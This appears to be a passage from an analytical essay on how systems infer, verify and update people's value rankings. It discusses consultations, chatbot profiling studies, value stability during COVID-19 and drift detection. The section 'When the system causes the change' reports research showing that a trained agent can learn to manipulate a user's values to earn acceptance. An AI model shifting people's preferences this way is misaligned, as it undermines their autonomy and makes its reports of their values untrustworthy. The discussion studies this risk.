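The case for trusting people's choices is that choosing requires them to give something up. If a survey asks people to divide 100 points among policy options, giving one option more points leaves fewer for the others, whereas anyone can claim to care about the landscape without giving up anything.

The case against trusting the inference over the person is that a choice can have several explanations. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who installs solar panels. The motive may be sustainability, saving money, both or neither. The owner may also disagree with whoever decided which values solar panels serve.

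Liscio bases his view that justifications should prevail on the work of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something is more than wanting it. Scheffler calls valuing "deliberatively consequential", meaning that a person who values privacy treats effects on privacy as reasons when deciding what to do. Liscio concludes that if people's values shaped a choice through deliberation, those values should appear in the reasons they give for it. In his example, Alice says that online privacy matters to her but shares a photo of her colleagues. The system should prioritize privacy because she mentioned it explicitly.

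This conclusion goes further than Scheffler's account, which concerns what people weigh while deciding. People write their justifications afterwards, and someone may choose on a hunch and then look for a respectable reason. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral choices come from intuition, not reasoning. They reply that they want to support legitimate participation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions.

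That reply works well for a public consultation, because a resident who gives officials a reason is asking them to respond to it, whether or not it caused her vote. It is less helpful for finding out what Alice values. If she never thinks about privacy when she is about to post a photo, by Scheffler's own standard she values it less than she says.

### The energy survey

Liscio compared people's choices with their justifications, using a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, and 876 of them justified at least one choice. Four annotators marked the values in these justifications, and Liscio kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking charge), cooperation and self-determination.

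To rank values from choices, he counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 justifications for that option mentioned it. He then scored each value by adding up the points a participant gave to the options it was relevant to. To rank values from justifications, he counted mentions of each value.

In an invented example, a resident gives 60 points to "Inhabitants do it themselves" and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. She justifies only the first choice, saying that residents should decide for themselves. The last column shows her scores under one of Liscio's methods, in which her justification overrides her choices.

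| Value | Points from choices | Mentions | Points after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Leadership | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Her choices put cost-effectiveness and nature above self-determination, the only value she mentioned. The method assumes that those two values had nothing to do with her first choice and removes the 60 points that choice gave them. Another rule then breaks ties in favour of values the person mentioned, which puts self-determination first.

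Oddly, the override also makes leadership and cooperation rank above nature, though she mentioned none of the three. Leadership and cooperation kept their points because they started level with self-determination. The method also treats her silence about cost as evidence that she cares less about it, which is as doubtful as it was for the values Amber never mentioned.

To test the methods, Liscio asked two evaluators who knew the survey to read participants' choices and justifications and judge which of two values each participant preferred. The table shows how often each method matched the evaluators on the 122 comparisons where the two agreed.

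| Method | Match with evaluators |
|---|---|
| Choices only | 27% |
| Choices, with justifications breaking ties | 44% |
| Choices, with justifications overriding them | 60% |
| Choices, corrected where reasons for different options conflict | 22% |
| Justifications only | 69% |
| All three corrections together | 71% |

Justifications clearly did better here, but the comparison was unfair to choices. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it got 100 points from everyone and ranked first or joint first whatever people chose. A finer measure of how strongly each option serves each value might have done much better. Combining choices with justifications also did only slightly better than using justifications alone, by three of the 122 comparisons.

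The larger problem is that the evaluators were outsiders. They agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made, and as readers they may have found written reasons more informative than points. The result shows that justifications lead a program to roughly the conclusions a human reader would draw, but not whether those conclusions are right, because nobody asked the residents.

Liscio also measured how far apart each person's two rankings were, using the Kemeny distance. For each pair of values, this distance adds 2 if the rankings put them in opposite orders and 1 if only one ranking ties them. Five values make ten pairs, so the maximum is 20. The average distance between the ranking from choices and the ranking from justifications was 8.0.

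Ties may account for much of the apparently serious conflict between what people do and what they say. The invented resident's two rankings differ by 10 points. Only 4 of those points come from real reversals, where her choices rank cost-effectiveness and nature above self-determination and her justification ranks them below it. The other 6 arise because her justification mentioned only one value, which left the rest tied at zero.

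A system can't question everyone, so Liscio tested whether it should start with the participants whose two rankings differ most. He trained a Dutch language model on the labelled justifications of 10% of participants, then gave it the correct labels for another 5% at a time. Starting with the most inconsistent participants did no better than choosing participants at random or using the standard technique of choosing the texts the model is least certain about. One possible reason is that the most inconsistent participants had written fewer justifications than average, so the model had less to learn from.

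No resident answered a question in this experiment either, since the "correct" labels were the ones annotators had already assigned. It therefore tested how to train a model efficiently, not what people would say about their own inconsistencies. An inconsistency might mean that the model mislabelled a sentence, that the resident thinks an option serves a different value, or that she acted against her own values, and asking her is the most direct way to find out which.

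### People who saw their inferred values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, showed people what a model had inferred about them. They recruited 20 people in their twenties, mostly students and young professionals, through personal and professional networks. Each chatted with "Day", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved like a curious friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over about 24 days, on subjects from Thai food to burnout.

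Participants also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which covers 19 values. A model then predicted each participant's answers using only the chats, and gave a reason for every answer. Participants first saw the results in a long interview.

The model gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time. It came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time, compared with 44% expected for two people answering at random. Across the values, the correlation between inferred and reported scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

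The model failed almost completely on some values, which these averages don't show. On self-direction of thought, the freedom to develop one's own ideas, it came within a point 74.6% of the time, but its weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones, was only 0.01. This is probably because nearly everyone in the group rated this value highly, so the model could usually come close without telling one person from another. Its weighted kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

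The model also made systematic errors. It overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power. It often treated silence as indifference, much as Liscio's override does. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. Trivial details also misled the model. Another participant rated the importance of being wealthy 5, but the model gave it 2, citing a cheap kebab he had mentioned having for lunch. The model also confused feeling ashamed with caring about public image. It gave a woman who described herself as "embarrassed to exist" 6 for avoiding being shamed by others, but she gave herself 3, explaining that she didn't much care what other people thought.

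Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their questionnaire and one from the model. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire chart and five the model's. If participants had chosen at random, at least 15 of the 20 would have picked the questionnaire chart only about 2% of the time. However, the test favoured the questionnaire, because participants may have recognised a chart built from their own answers.

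The five who preferred the model's chart had some good reasons. One realised that she had misread several questions. Another thought that, as a Korean, she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and said she would be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. People also react to a questionnaire's wording. One participant hesitated over wanting a "secure and stable" country because she worried that it would make her sound like a Republican. A person's questionnaire answers are therefore good evidence, but a system shouldn't treat them as the standard for judging every inference.

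All 20 participants had signed a consent form, yet several felt exposed when they saw how much the system had drawn from small talk. One said that Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background. Although 70% said they did not feel uneasy about an AI analysing their conversations, 17 of the 20 worried about companies building value profiles this way. This suggests that many were more concerned about who would hold the results than about the analysis.

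### Is agreement evidence of accuracy or of persuasion?

Many participants changed their minds after reading the model's reasons. The man who had rated national security 5 read that he had never discussed it, and told the interviewer that the model was right because "I just don't think about it". But he had learned only that the subject had not come up in a month of chats with a friendly bot, which told him nothing new about himself. Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement.

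The woman who had misread questions is a different case, because the model's reasons led her to something she could check by rereading the questions. When an explanation gives a person something to check in this way, their agreement is some evidence that the model was right.

A third participant's case is harder to judge. She rated caring for nature 5, the model rated it 2, and she accepted the difference as fair because she does little to protect the environment. She may have learned something true about her values, or she may have accepted, without noticing, that only actions show what a person values. People who favour choices as evidence of values and people who favour justifications disagree about this.

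There is some evidence that people don't accept just any account of themselves. In another part of the interview, participants rated how much answers an AI had written on their behalf were "like me", without knowing how the AI had produced them. On personal questions, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6, while answers from a persona with opposite values averaged 2.27. But the ratings reflected style as well as values, so familiar phrases could have raised the score for the chat-based answers. Participants also weren't given an argument that the opposite persona was who they really were.

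A better test would give some participants a false profile with an equally fluent explanation, and tell them the truth afterwards. If they accepted it nearly as often as a real one, acceptance would be very weak evidence that a profile is accurate. Researchers could also record each person's ranking before and after the explanation, then see which ranking better predicts later choices. Yun and colleagues did neither, and they say that they measured perceived rather than actual fit.

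A system that has inferred someone's values may be unusually good at changing that person's mind. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that responses matched to people's values are likely to be more persuasive to them. The Zurich experiment on Reddit did not test this, because its profiles contained no value rankings.

### When the questionnaire has the last word

One way to avoid the problem is to make the model follow people's questionnaire answers as given. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested how well this works. They selected 152 very different value profiles from 959 Americans who completed the 57-item questionnaire. A language model wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict.

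For each request, the researchers' system identifies the relevant values and tells the model to favour the two that matter most to the person. It also names relevant values the person cares less about. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then rates how strongly the advice expresses each value. The researchers scored each method by the correlation between these ratings and the person's own ranking, counting only the values relevant to the request.

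The correlation was 0.13 with no information about the person, and adding age, gender, ethnicity and politics did not change it. Supplying the full profile raised it to 0.29, but supplying only the two selected values raised it more, to 0.37. The best method also gave the model extra training for each value and reached 0.52.

The models followed some values much less readily than others. They did best for people who put care for others first, next best for those who favoured tradition, conformity and security, and worst for those whose top values were power, status, achievement or wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models have a cautious, helpful default that conflicts with this last group of values. If so, someone who puts power first could lose out twice, since the model in Yun and colleagues' study also tended to underestimate power when inferring values.

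These scores depend heavily on how GPT-4o-mini interpreted the advice. When 51 people rated a sample of responses, they saw only slightly more of the intended values in advice written with the two selected values than in ordinary advice (4.62 against 4.44 on a six-point scale). The people whose profiles the system used never saw the advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh left them out because people asked whether advice reflects their values may instead judge whether they like it. The concern is fair, but leaving them out meant that none of them could object that their profile was wrong or that the system had picked the wrong two values for the problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation may raise different values for different people.

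### What a dissent channel needs

Whether Amber is right about her values is a separate question from whether officials may use a ranking she rejects. On the first question, none of the four kinds of evidence should always override the others.

On the second question, she should have the final say. The ranking is supposed to represent her in a consultation, as a ballot represents a voter, and election officials count a ballot as marked even if they suspect the voter would be happier with the other candidate. If she rejects the ranking, the people running the consultation should use her version or leave her out. Researchers who only want to describe how people behave can keep their own estimate, as long as they report that she disputes it.

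Liscio leaves open how to build dissent channels into software, but suggests that people could adjust their estimated ranking directly and tell the system how much weight to give their choices relative to their justifications. Scheffler's account cannot settle the dispute over that weighting for everyone, but Amber could use the second option to settle it for herself.

A single "I disagree" button would not be enough, because different objections require different changes. These are invented examples.

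| Amber's objection | What the operator has to change |
|---|---|
| "I was annoyed at people dodging the rules, not worried about infection." | The label on that sentence, and every total that includes it |
| "Privacy matters most to me, and it isn't on your list." | The list of values, and the labels on comments already read with the old list |
| "Three votes can't show what I care about most." | The ranking, which should show ties or "unknown" |
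| "It's accurate, but I don't want officials to have it." | Her permission, and any copies already sent |

Amber needs to see which sentence led to which label to make the first objection. Yun and colleagues recommend showing people the evidence behind each inference, how uncertain it is, and the reasons for and against it. They also suggest asking people what they think before showing them the model's answer. The order matters because once Amber has read a fluent explanation, nobody can find out what she would have answered without it.

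Someone also has to rule on objections that the operator disputes, and it probably shouldn't be the model that made the inference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a model grading the logic of advice gave lower marks to advice favouring personal goals, and they suspect it was partly marking down the values themselves. A model reviewing complaints could have the same bias against people who say they care most about money or status.

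Many people will never use the channel for rejecting inferred values. Liscio notes that extra effort may put participants off, so operators should not count silence as approval. Others can't use the channel because they don't know the inference exists. Yun and colleagues point out that people who talk about their relatives and flatmates help a system profile those people too. If the system infers from Amber's comment that her father values autonomy, he has no chance to object.

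### How people could game it

If people can correct the values a system infers for them, they can also lie about their values. Liscio warns that participants may misreport their values or deliberately mislead their software agents. He recommends working with economists and social scientists on rules that reward honesty, and measuring how many dishonest participants a system can tolerate.

The effect of a false report depends on the rule for combining rankings, as in the earlier example of five people. Suppose ten residents score the importance of autonomy from 0 to 10. Nine give it 4 and Amber honestly gives it 6, so the average is 4.2. If she sees this and changes her score to 10, the average rises to 4.6. The median, the middle score, stays at 4 whatever score she gives. The utilitarian rule behaves like this median. It resists exaggeration, but for the same reason it gives an honest person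 with unusual values very little influence. Officials could instead collect corrections before publishing any group result, so that people would find it harder to know which way to exaggerate. This would do little against an organised campaign that tells its members in advance which value to claim.

Flagging corrections as suspect when they conflict with a person's earlier choices would wrongly flag many honest participants, because the average gap of 8.0 in the energy survey came from people with no obvious reason to lie.

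Operators can also manipulate the objection process. They could require a long form to object, pre-select "this looks right", or show each person a persuasive explanation first, then announce that 95% of residents accepted their profiles. Publishing how many people opened their profile, how many objected and how many objections led to a change would make this harder. An outside auditor could go further by planting errors in the profiles of volunteers who had agreed to the test, and counting how many errors the volunteers noticed and got corrected.

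## How much do a person's values change with situation and time?

Amber's 2020 ranking could mislead officials in the 2022 consultation on security cameras if people's values are unstable. Schwartz holds that a person who puts security before self-direction at home will do the same at work. Liscio and colleagues expect rankings to vary with context; in their example, someone puts safety above freedom only in a pandemic.

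The two views are closer than they sound, because a person with a fixed ranking can still make opposite choices. Suppose Amber gives freedom a weight of 6 and safety a weight of 4, and judges a curfew by multiplying each weight by the curfew's effect on that value. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Effect on freedom | Effect on safety | Amber's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | −5 | +1 | 6 × (−5) + 4 × 1 = −26 |
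| Pandemic | −5 | +9 | 6 × (−5) + 4 × 9 = +6 |

She opposes the curfew in an ordinary year and supports it in the pandemic, although freedom matters more to her than safety both times. An observer who saw only her support would wrongly conclude that safety had come to matter more. This is consistent with Schwartz's view that the trade-off among the relevant values guides what people do. The disagreement is about whether the weights people give their values change too.

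### Asking about home and university

*Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* (De Wet et al., 2019) tested Schwartz's claim on 52 sociology students in Austria and 61 in South Africa. The students filled in the questionnaire in its usual form, then again with their family or home in mind, and two weeks later with their university in mind.

The students seemed to hold the same set of values everywhere, but the setting they were thinking about had some influence on how they prioritised those values. This result counts against the strict version of Schwartz's claim, though it gives little support to the idea that people's rankings change drastically from one setting to another.

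The test's design could have exaggerated the effect of the setting. The students answered the university version two weeks after the others, so some of the difference may be due to time. They also answered the first two versions one after the other, and may have guessed that the researchers expected different answers.

### Stability over months and years

Psychologists usually measure stability by giving the same people a questionnaire twice and correlating the answers. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, did this with 187 Italians in July and November 2020. He combined Schwartz's values into four groups.

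| Group | Values in it | Correlation over about 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | 0.78 |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | 0.77 |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | 0.73 |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | 0.71 |

These correlations are high for a 21-item questionnaire, which is so imprecise that they would fall below 1 even if nobody's values changed. But they don't show that each person's ranking of values stayed the same, because each correlation compares people with one another on a single group of values. Suppose everyone's score for safety rises by two points while their scores for freedom stay the same. The people who cared most about safety still do, so the correlation for safety is 1. Yet anyone who had put freedom one point ahead of safety now ranks safety above freedom.

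Individuals' values can also change while the average stays stable. The average importance of all four groups of values barely changed between July, when the virus was in retreat, and November, at the peak of Italy's second wave. But Vecchione used a statistical model that separates change from measurement error, and found that people differed significantly in how much their values had changed. Those whose finances had worsened during the pandemic tended to give more importance to conservation values than before.

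The evidence is mixed on the usual view that values form in youth and become more stable with age. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch, 2024) cites several studies that found that older people's values changed markedly, generally after drastic changes in their lives.

### Did safety overtake freedom in the pandemic?

The best evidence on Liscio's example comes from panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, especially those that began before the pandemic. Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, questioned 215 adults in June 2019, then again two and four weeks into Poland's first lockdown. These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, for the values closest to safety and freedom.

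| Value | Nine months before | Two weeks in | Four weeks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.89 |
| Societal security | 5.00 | 5.11 | 5.05 |
| Self-direction of thought | 4.84 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Self-direction of action | 5.02 | 5.09 | 5.11 |

Both kinds of security rose by 0.11 points, about a seventh of a standard deviation, but after four weeks they were no longer reliably above their starting level. Self-direction of thought rose more and stayed up, while the rise in self-direction of action was too small to be reliable. This group valued safety and freedom equally before the lockdown, and valued freedom slightly more four weeks into it. Perhaps people value their independence more once a government has restricted it.

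The 215 were what remained of a national sample of 1,161, and they were about ten years older on average, so they may not represent Poland as a whole.

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, conservation values, such as safety, became more important to Australians, and openness to change, which includes freedom, became less important. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) reports this finding, using data from the three years before the pandemic and surveys of 2,321 people in April 2020 and 1,442 at the end of that year. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the same researchers add that conservation values had not returned to their earlier level by late 2020, but that independence had also gained importance by then. The University of Western Australia's *Personal values found to backflip during COVID-19* (2021) describes this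 later rise in self-direction as dramatic. It also says openness values were already declining before the pandemic, so COVID-19 can't explain all of the early fall.

Only a French study shows safety clearly overtaking freedom. Bonetto, Dezecache and colleagues (2021), in *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak, perceived threat and their relationships*, recruited 1,025 people through social media during the first lockdown, though about a quarter left the later questions unanswered. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score for security rose from 57 in "usual" life to 71 during the pandemic, while self-direction fell from 73 to 65.

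But the participants rated their usual values and their current values in one sitting, after the lockdown had begun, so this was not a panel study. Anyone who answers the same 21 questions twice in this way can see that the researchers are interested in the difference, and may exaggerate it. Bonetto and colleagues also say that the Polish study found a decrease in self-direction, but its figures show an increase.

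Other studies give the example little support. *Pandemic and value change* reports that the importance of security did not change among 995 Austrians surveyed in May 2020 and again in spring 2021, a result it calls surprising. However, security could have become more important before the first survey. Between January 2019 and January 2022, Hannes and colleagues asked 1,328 German students, a different group each time, to weigh twelve values while working on a real decision of their own. The only lasting change was a rise in the weight given to "Freedom and Independence". The twelve values included financial security but not health, so the study could not show how the students weighed freedom against safety from the virus.

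Studies of earlier crises suggest that people often come to value security more, but that the change may be brief. According to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, young Israelis valued security more and self-direction less during the 2006 war with Lebanon. Finnish adolescents also valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its importance to them soon returned to its previous level.

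This is evidence against the idea that the pandemic made people in general put safety first for long. Liscio's example is narrower and concerns how a particular person ranks the two values when deciding on pandemic rules. The Polish questionnaire asked people what mattered to them in life, so someone could have given the same answers throughout and still have put safety first when thinking about lockdown. The French questions came closer to testing this, but with a weaker method.

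### Four explanations for one vote

Suppose Amber ranked safety and health first in 2020 but votes against the security cameras in 2022. Her vote could have at least four explanations, with different implications for her old ranking.

| What happened | Amber in 2022 | Is her 2020 ranking still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Another value became relevant | Cameras raise the question of privacy, which reopening restaurants did not. | Yes, but it leaves out a value she needs for this decision. |
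| A value changed its meaning | "Safety" meant protection from infection. Now it means protection from crime. | Only for the old meaning. |
| Her ranking changed | Two years of restrictions have made her care more about autonomy than safety. | No |
| The answer is noise | She was tired and ticked the wrong box. | Possibly, since this vote is no evidence either way. |

Her vote looks the same in all four cases, so if officials replaced her ranking after every surprising vote, they would often replace a good ranking.

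A change of meaning is easy to miss because the word on the list stays the same. Questionnaire researchers can check for it in groups by testing whether each question relates to the others in the same way at both times. In Vecchione's data, nearly all the questions passed this test. The exception described someone who likes to "spoil" herself. This question's connection to the other openness questions had changed, perhaps because people had fewer ways to spoil themselves in November 2020. The test can't be run on Amber's two or three comments.

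Relevance and rank are also hard to separate, because a value that is relevant often enough may move up the ranking. Hannes and colleagues describe a model by the psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin in which values change either automatically, when something in the surroundings brings a value to mind without the person noticing, or through effort, when the person consciously reconsiders what matters to them. In both cases a single occasion usually has only a temporary effect, but repetition or one overwhelming event can make the change last. By this account, daily news of full hospitals could first make safety relevant to Amber's decisions and eventually make it more important to her.

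### Asking the same moral question again

In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish real change from noise by asking participants the same moral questions over several days. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented patients and chose who in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinking habits before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

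Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. They ranged from the easiest, in which one patient was better on seven of the eight features, to the hardest, in which each patient was better on four. The order of the features and the position of the patients varied to make participants less likely to recognise a pair.

The study had 1,410 participants, but the results cover the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks. For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how consistently a participant answered:

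response stability = times the participant chose their usual patient / times the pair appeared

The "usual" patient is the one the participant chose at least half the time, so the score lies between 0.5 and 1. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times would score 0.8.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who chose by coin toss would do so about 38% of the time over ten showings and about 34% over six. These figures are below 50% because the usual answer is whichever patient the person chose more often. Participants were much more consistent than chance, even on the hardest pairs, but a system that learned from a single answer to a hard pair would fairly often learn the wrong one.

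Participants were less consistent when the two patients were close in priority by the participants' own standards, when they considered more features and when they thought for longer. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are not just random noise. But lower consistency in close cases doesn't support that conclusion, because noise has the largest effect there. In the standard model that the researchers use, a participant with fixed values and some random error in her judgements would choose the patient she gives lower priority 2% of the time if the patients are 4 points apart on her own scale, and 12% of the time if they are 2 points apart. If they are level, she would choose each patient half the time.

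### Did the participants' priorities change?

To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's 60 answers in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict answers to the same 10,000 random pairs. They measured model stability by how often the two sets of predictions agreed beyond chance, much like the kappa used to measure agreement between annotators.

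Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The stability of a person's models correlated more strongly (0.65) with how consistently that person answered the repeated pairs. One would expect this if much of the apparent change were noise, because a model fitted to 60 partly random answers will differ between sessions even if the person's priorities don't.

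The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, which gave four types. Because the cutoff is the median, about half the participants count as "unstable" on each measure.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | Participants | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more on the most important one over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in the same way |
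| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in their importance |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, whose importance shifted considerably |

AI models predicted the choices of some types of people much better than others. Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on half of everyone's answers together, but this model made more errors than the individual networks for every type.

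Errors that grow over time are better evidence of real change than errors that are just frequent, since noise makes a person equally hard to predict tomorrow and next week. For the participants who were unstable on both measures, the researchers trained models on each of four sessions, and errors grew slightly for three of them. The paper's figures imply that the error rate of a model trained on the first session was roughly 4 percentage points higher after 240 further questions than after 10. Some participants' priorities probably drifted, but most of the 16-point gap must have another cause, such as noise or ways of deciding that are too complicated to learn from a few hundred choices.

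The experiment covered only days, and the answers did not affect whether anyone got a kidney. It is better evidence of how much noise to expect in moral choices than of how much values change over a lifetime.

### Which ranking counts after a change?

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's values and ignore others, such as those due to fatigue. These can be hard to tell apart. In their own study, the participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been getting tired, or they may have learned through practice what mattered to them. Their earlier, fuller judgements are the better guide if they were tired, and their later ones are better if they had learned. Choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons too.

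Even perfect knowledge of the reasons would not settle every case, because a person can rank the same options differently at two times and be sincere, rested and well informed both times. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses the most extreme cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what it will be like, and becoming a parent may change what she cares about. Her present values may therefore be a poor guide to how she will judge the outcome, and she doesn't yet know her future values. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

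In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves like a group making a joint decision. Each self's view of an option gets a weight, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose Amber in 2020 would have rated the cameras at +6 and Amber in 2022 rates them at −4. If both selves count equally, the average is +1 and she should support the cameras. If the earlier self gets only a quarter of the weight, the average is −1.5 and she should oppose them.

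The result depends on how much weight each self gets, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights. This is reasonable for someone making her own decision, but a system that set Amber's weights would be deciding for her which of her selves to favor. The method also requires a common scale for how strongly each self feels, and a ranking gives only the order of its preferences.

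One reason to follow the earlier ranking is that the person asked for this in advance. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears losing his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. When he does ask in middle age, she has some reason to refuse, because she made her promise to the young man. Amber made no such arrangement when she commented on restaurants and nursing homes.

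In a consultation, the later ranking should therefore normally prevail, because Amber is there to say what she thinks. Her 2020 ranking should no more count against her than her ballot from the last election, though it is still a reason to ask her what changed. This default doesn't help with patients who can no longer express a view, whose earlier and later wishes may conflict.

Relying on people's current values is harder to justify when officials are making a lasting decision. Polish respondents' concern for security had begun to fall back four weeks into lockdown. A ranking of their values from the second week might have been accurate but still a bad basis for installing cameras that would stay up for twenty years. Officials could use the current ranking for temporary rules and ask residents again before making those rules permanent.

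### When the system causes the change

All of this assumes that the system tracking Amber's values didn't influence them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues use mathematical models to study systems that can affect what people want. They show that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing those preferences, including in ways people wouldn't want.

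Suppose Amber's software agent scores a point whenever she accepts the ranking it shows her. It can earn points by inferring her values more accurately, or by showing her arguments that bring her values closer to the ranking. An acceptance earns the same point either way, and changing her values may be easier. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns points, so the agent could learn to manipulate her without intending to.

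Choosing either Amber's earlier or later values then creates problems. If the system must satisfy the values she has at the end, it has an incentive to give her values that are easy to satisfy. If it must satisfy the values she had at the start, it has no incentive to persuade her, but it will keep acting on views she may have outgrown. The system could instead take only actions that all of her selves would approve of, but there may be very few of these. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

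A system can also change people's values without being rewarded for it. In Bardi and Goodwin's model, only asking people about their priorities can start the effortful route to a change. In Yun and colleagues' study, a participant who had rated national security highly conceded after reading the AI model's reason for a low score. If he had then filled in the questionnaire again, his new answer would have looked like a change in his values, but it would not have shown that the system caused the change.

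Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the period over which a system tries to maximise its score can help somewhat. An agent trained only to predict Amber's next vote gains nothing from spending weeks changing her mind. But it could still influence that vote if she sees the prediction before voting.

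## How can a system detect that inferred values no longer apply?

A system can look for two signs that an old value ranking may no longer apply: the decision is unlike the ones the ranking came from, or the person has started to choose differently. Machine learning researchers call the first a covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and the second concept drift, a change in how inputs lead to outputs. In value inference, the inputs are the subject and setting of a decision, and the output is what the person chooses.

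### New subjects and new priorities

The consultation on security cameras changes the inputs. A program can detect this before Amber votes by comparing the texts of the two consultations. For example, a model can be trained to predict whether a proposal dates from 2020 or 2022. If the model is right only about half the time, the proposals are much alike. If it is nearly always right, because words such as "recordings" and "burglary" identify the year, the old ranking comes from a different kind of decision.

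This comparison doesn't show whether Amber ranks her values differently when the subject is cameras. It also can't detect when her priorities on an old subject have changed. Suppose officials ask in 2022, in the same words as in 2020, whether restaurants should stay open during a new wave of infections. If Amber now puts autonomy before safety, the system can't learn this from the text, only from her new choices or by asking her.

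An apparent change in priorities may instead be a change in inputs that the system can't observe. If Amber now votes to keep restaurants open, she may have changed how she ranks safety and autonomy, or she may have taken a job in a restaurant, which makes economic security relevant to her vote. A system with data on her job would have no reason to revise its estimate of that ranking.

### A running test of Amber's choices

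A standard way to notice a change as new choices arrive is the cumulative sum test, which engineers first used to spot faults in factory production. Suppose Amber has often had to choose between safety and freedom, and has chosen safety 80% of the time. The test compares two hypotheses: her rate is still 80%, or it has dropped to 40%. (These numbers are invented.) Each new choice adds the logarithm of how much more likely that choice is under the second hypothesis than under the first:

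she chooses freedom: ln(0.6 / 0.2) = +1.10

she chooses safety: ln(0.4 / 0.8) = −0.69

The sum never goes below zero. Otherwise, years of consistent choices would push it so far down that a later change would take years to show. The system raises an alarm when the sum reaches 3.0.

| Amber's choice | Added | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.69 | 0 |
| Freedom | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| Safety | −0.69 | 0.41 |
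| Freedom | +1.10 | 1.50 |
| Freedom | +1.10 | 2.60 |
| Freedom | +1.10 | 3.70 (alarm) |

Starting from zero, three choices of freedom in a row are enough to raise the alarm. If Amber's rate has dropped to 40%, the sum rises by an average of 0.38 per choice (0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69), so it takes roughly eight choices to reach 3.0. An exact calculation gives about seven, because the sum can't fall below zero. If her rate hasn't changed, the test still raises a false alarm about once every 100 choices. A threshold of 5.0 would make false alarms much rarer, but it would take about 13 choices to detect a real change.

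The test works best for the size of change it assumes. If Amber's rate drops only to 65%, the test takes about 22 choices on average to raise an alarm, and the system uses a somewhat outdated ranking until then.

An alarm also doesn't show why Amber's choices changed. If she is tired and ticks boxes at random, she will choose freedom half the time and set off the alarm after about ten choices, nearly as soon as if she had reconsidered her values. Some noise is normal. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study departed from their usual answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time. Tzeng and Dignum describe another cause, short-term compromise. In their example, an employee who values honesty withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to. They expect people to return to their values over time, so a system that revised its ranking of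 the employee's values during the negotiation would soon be wrong.

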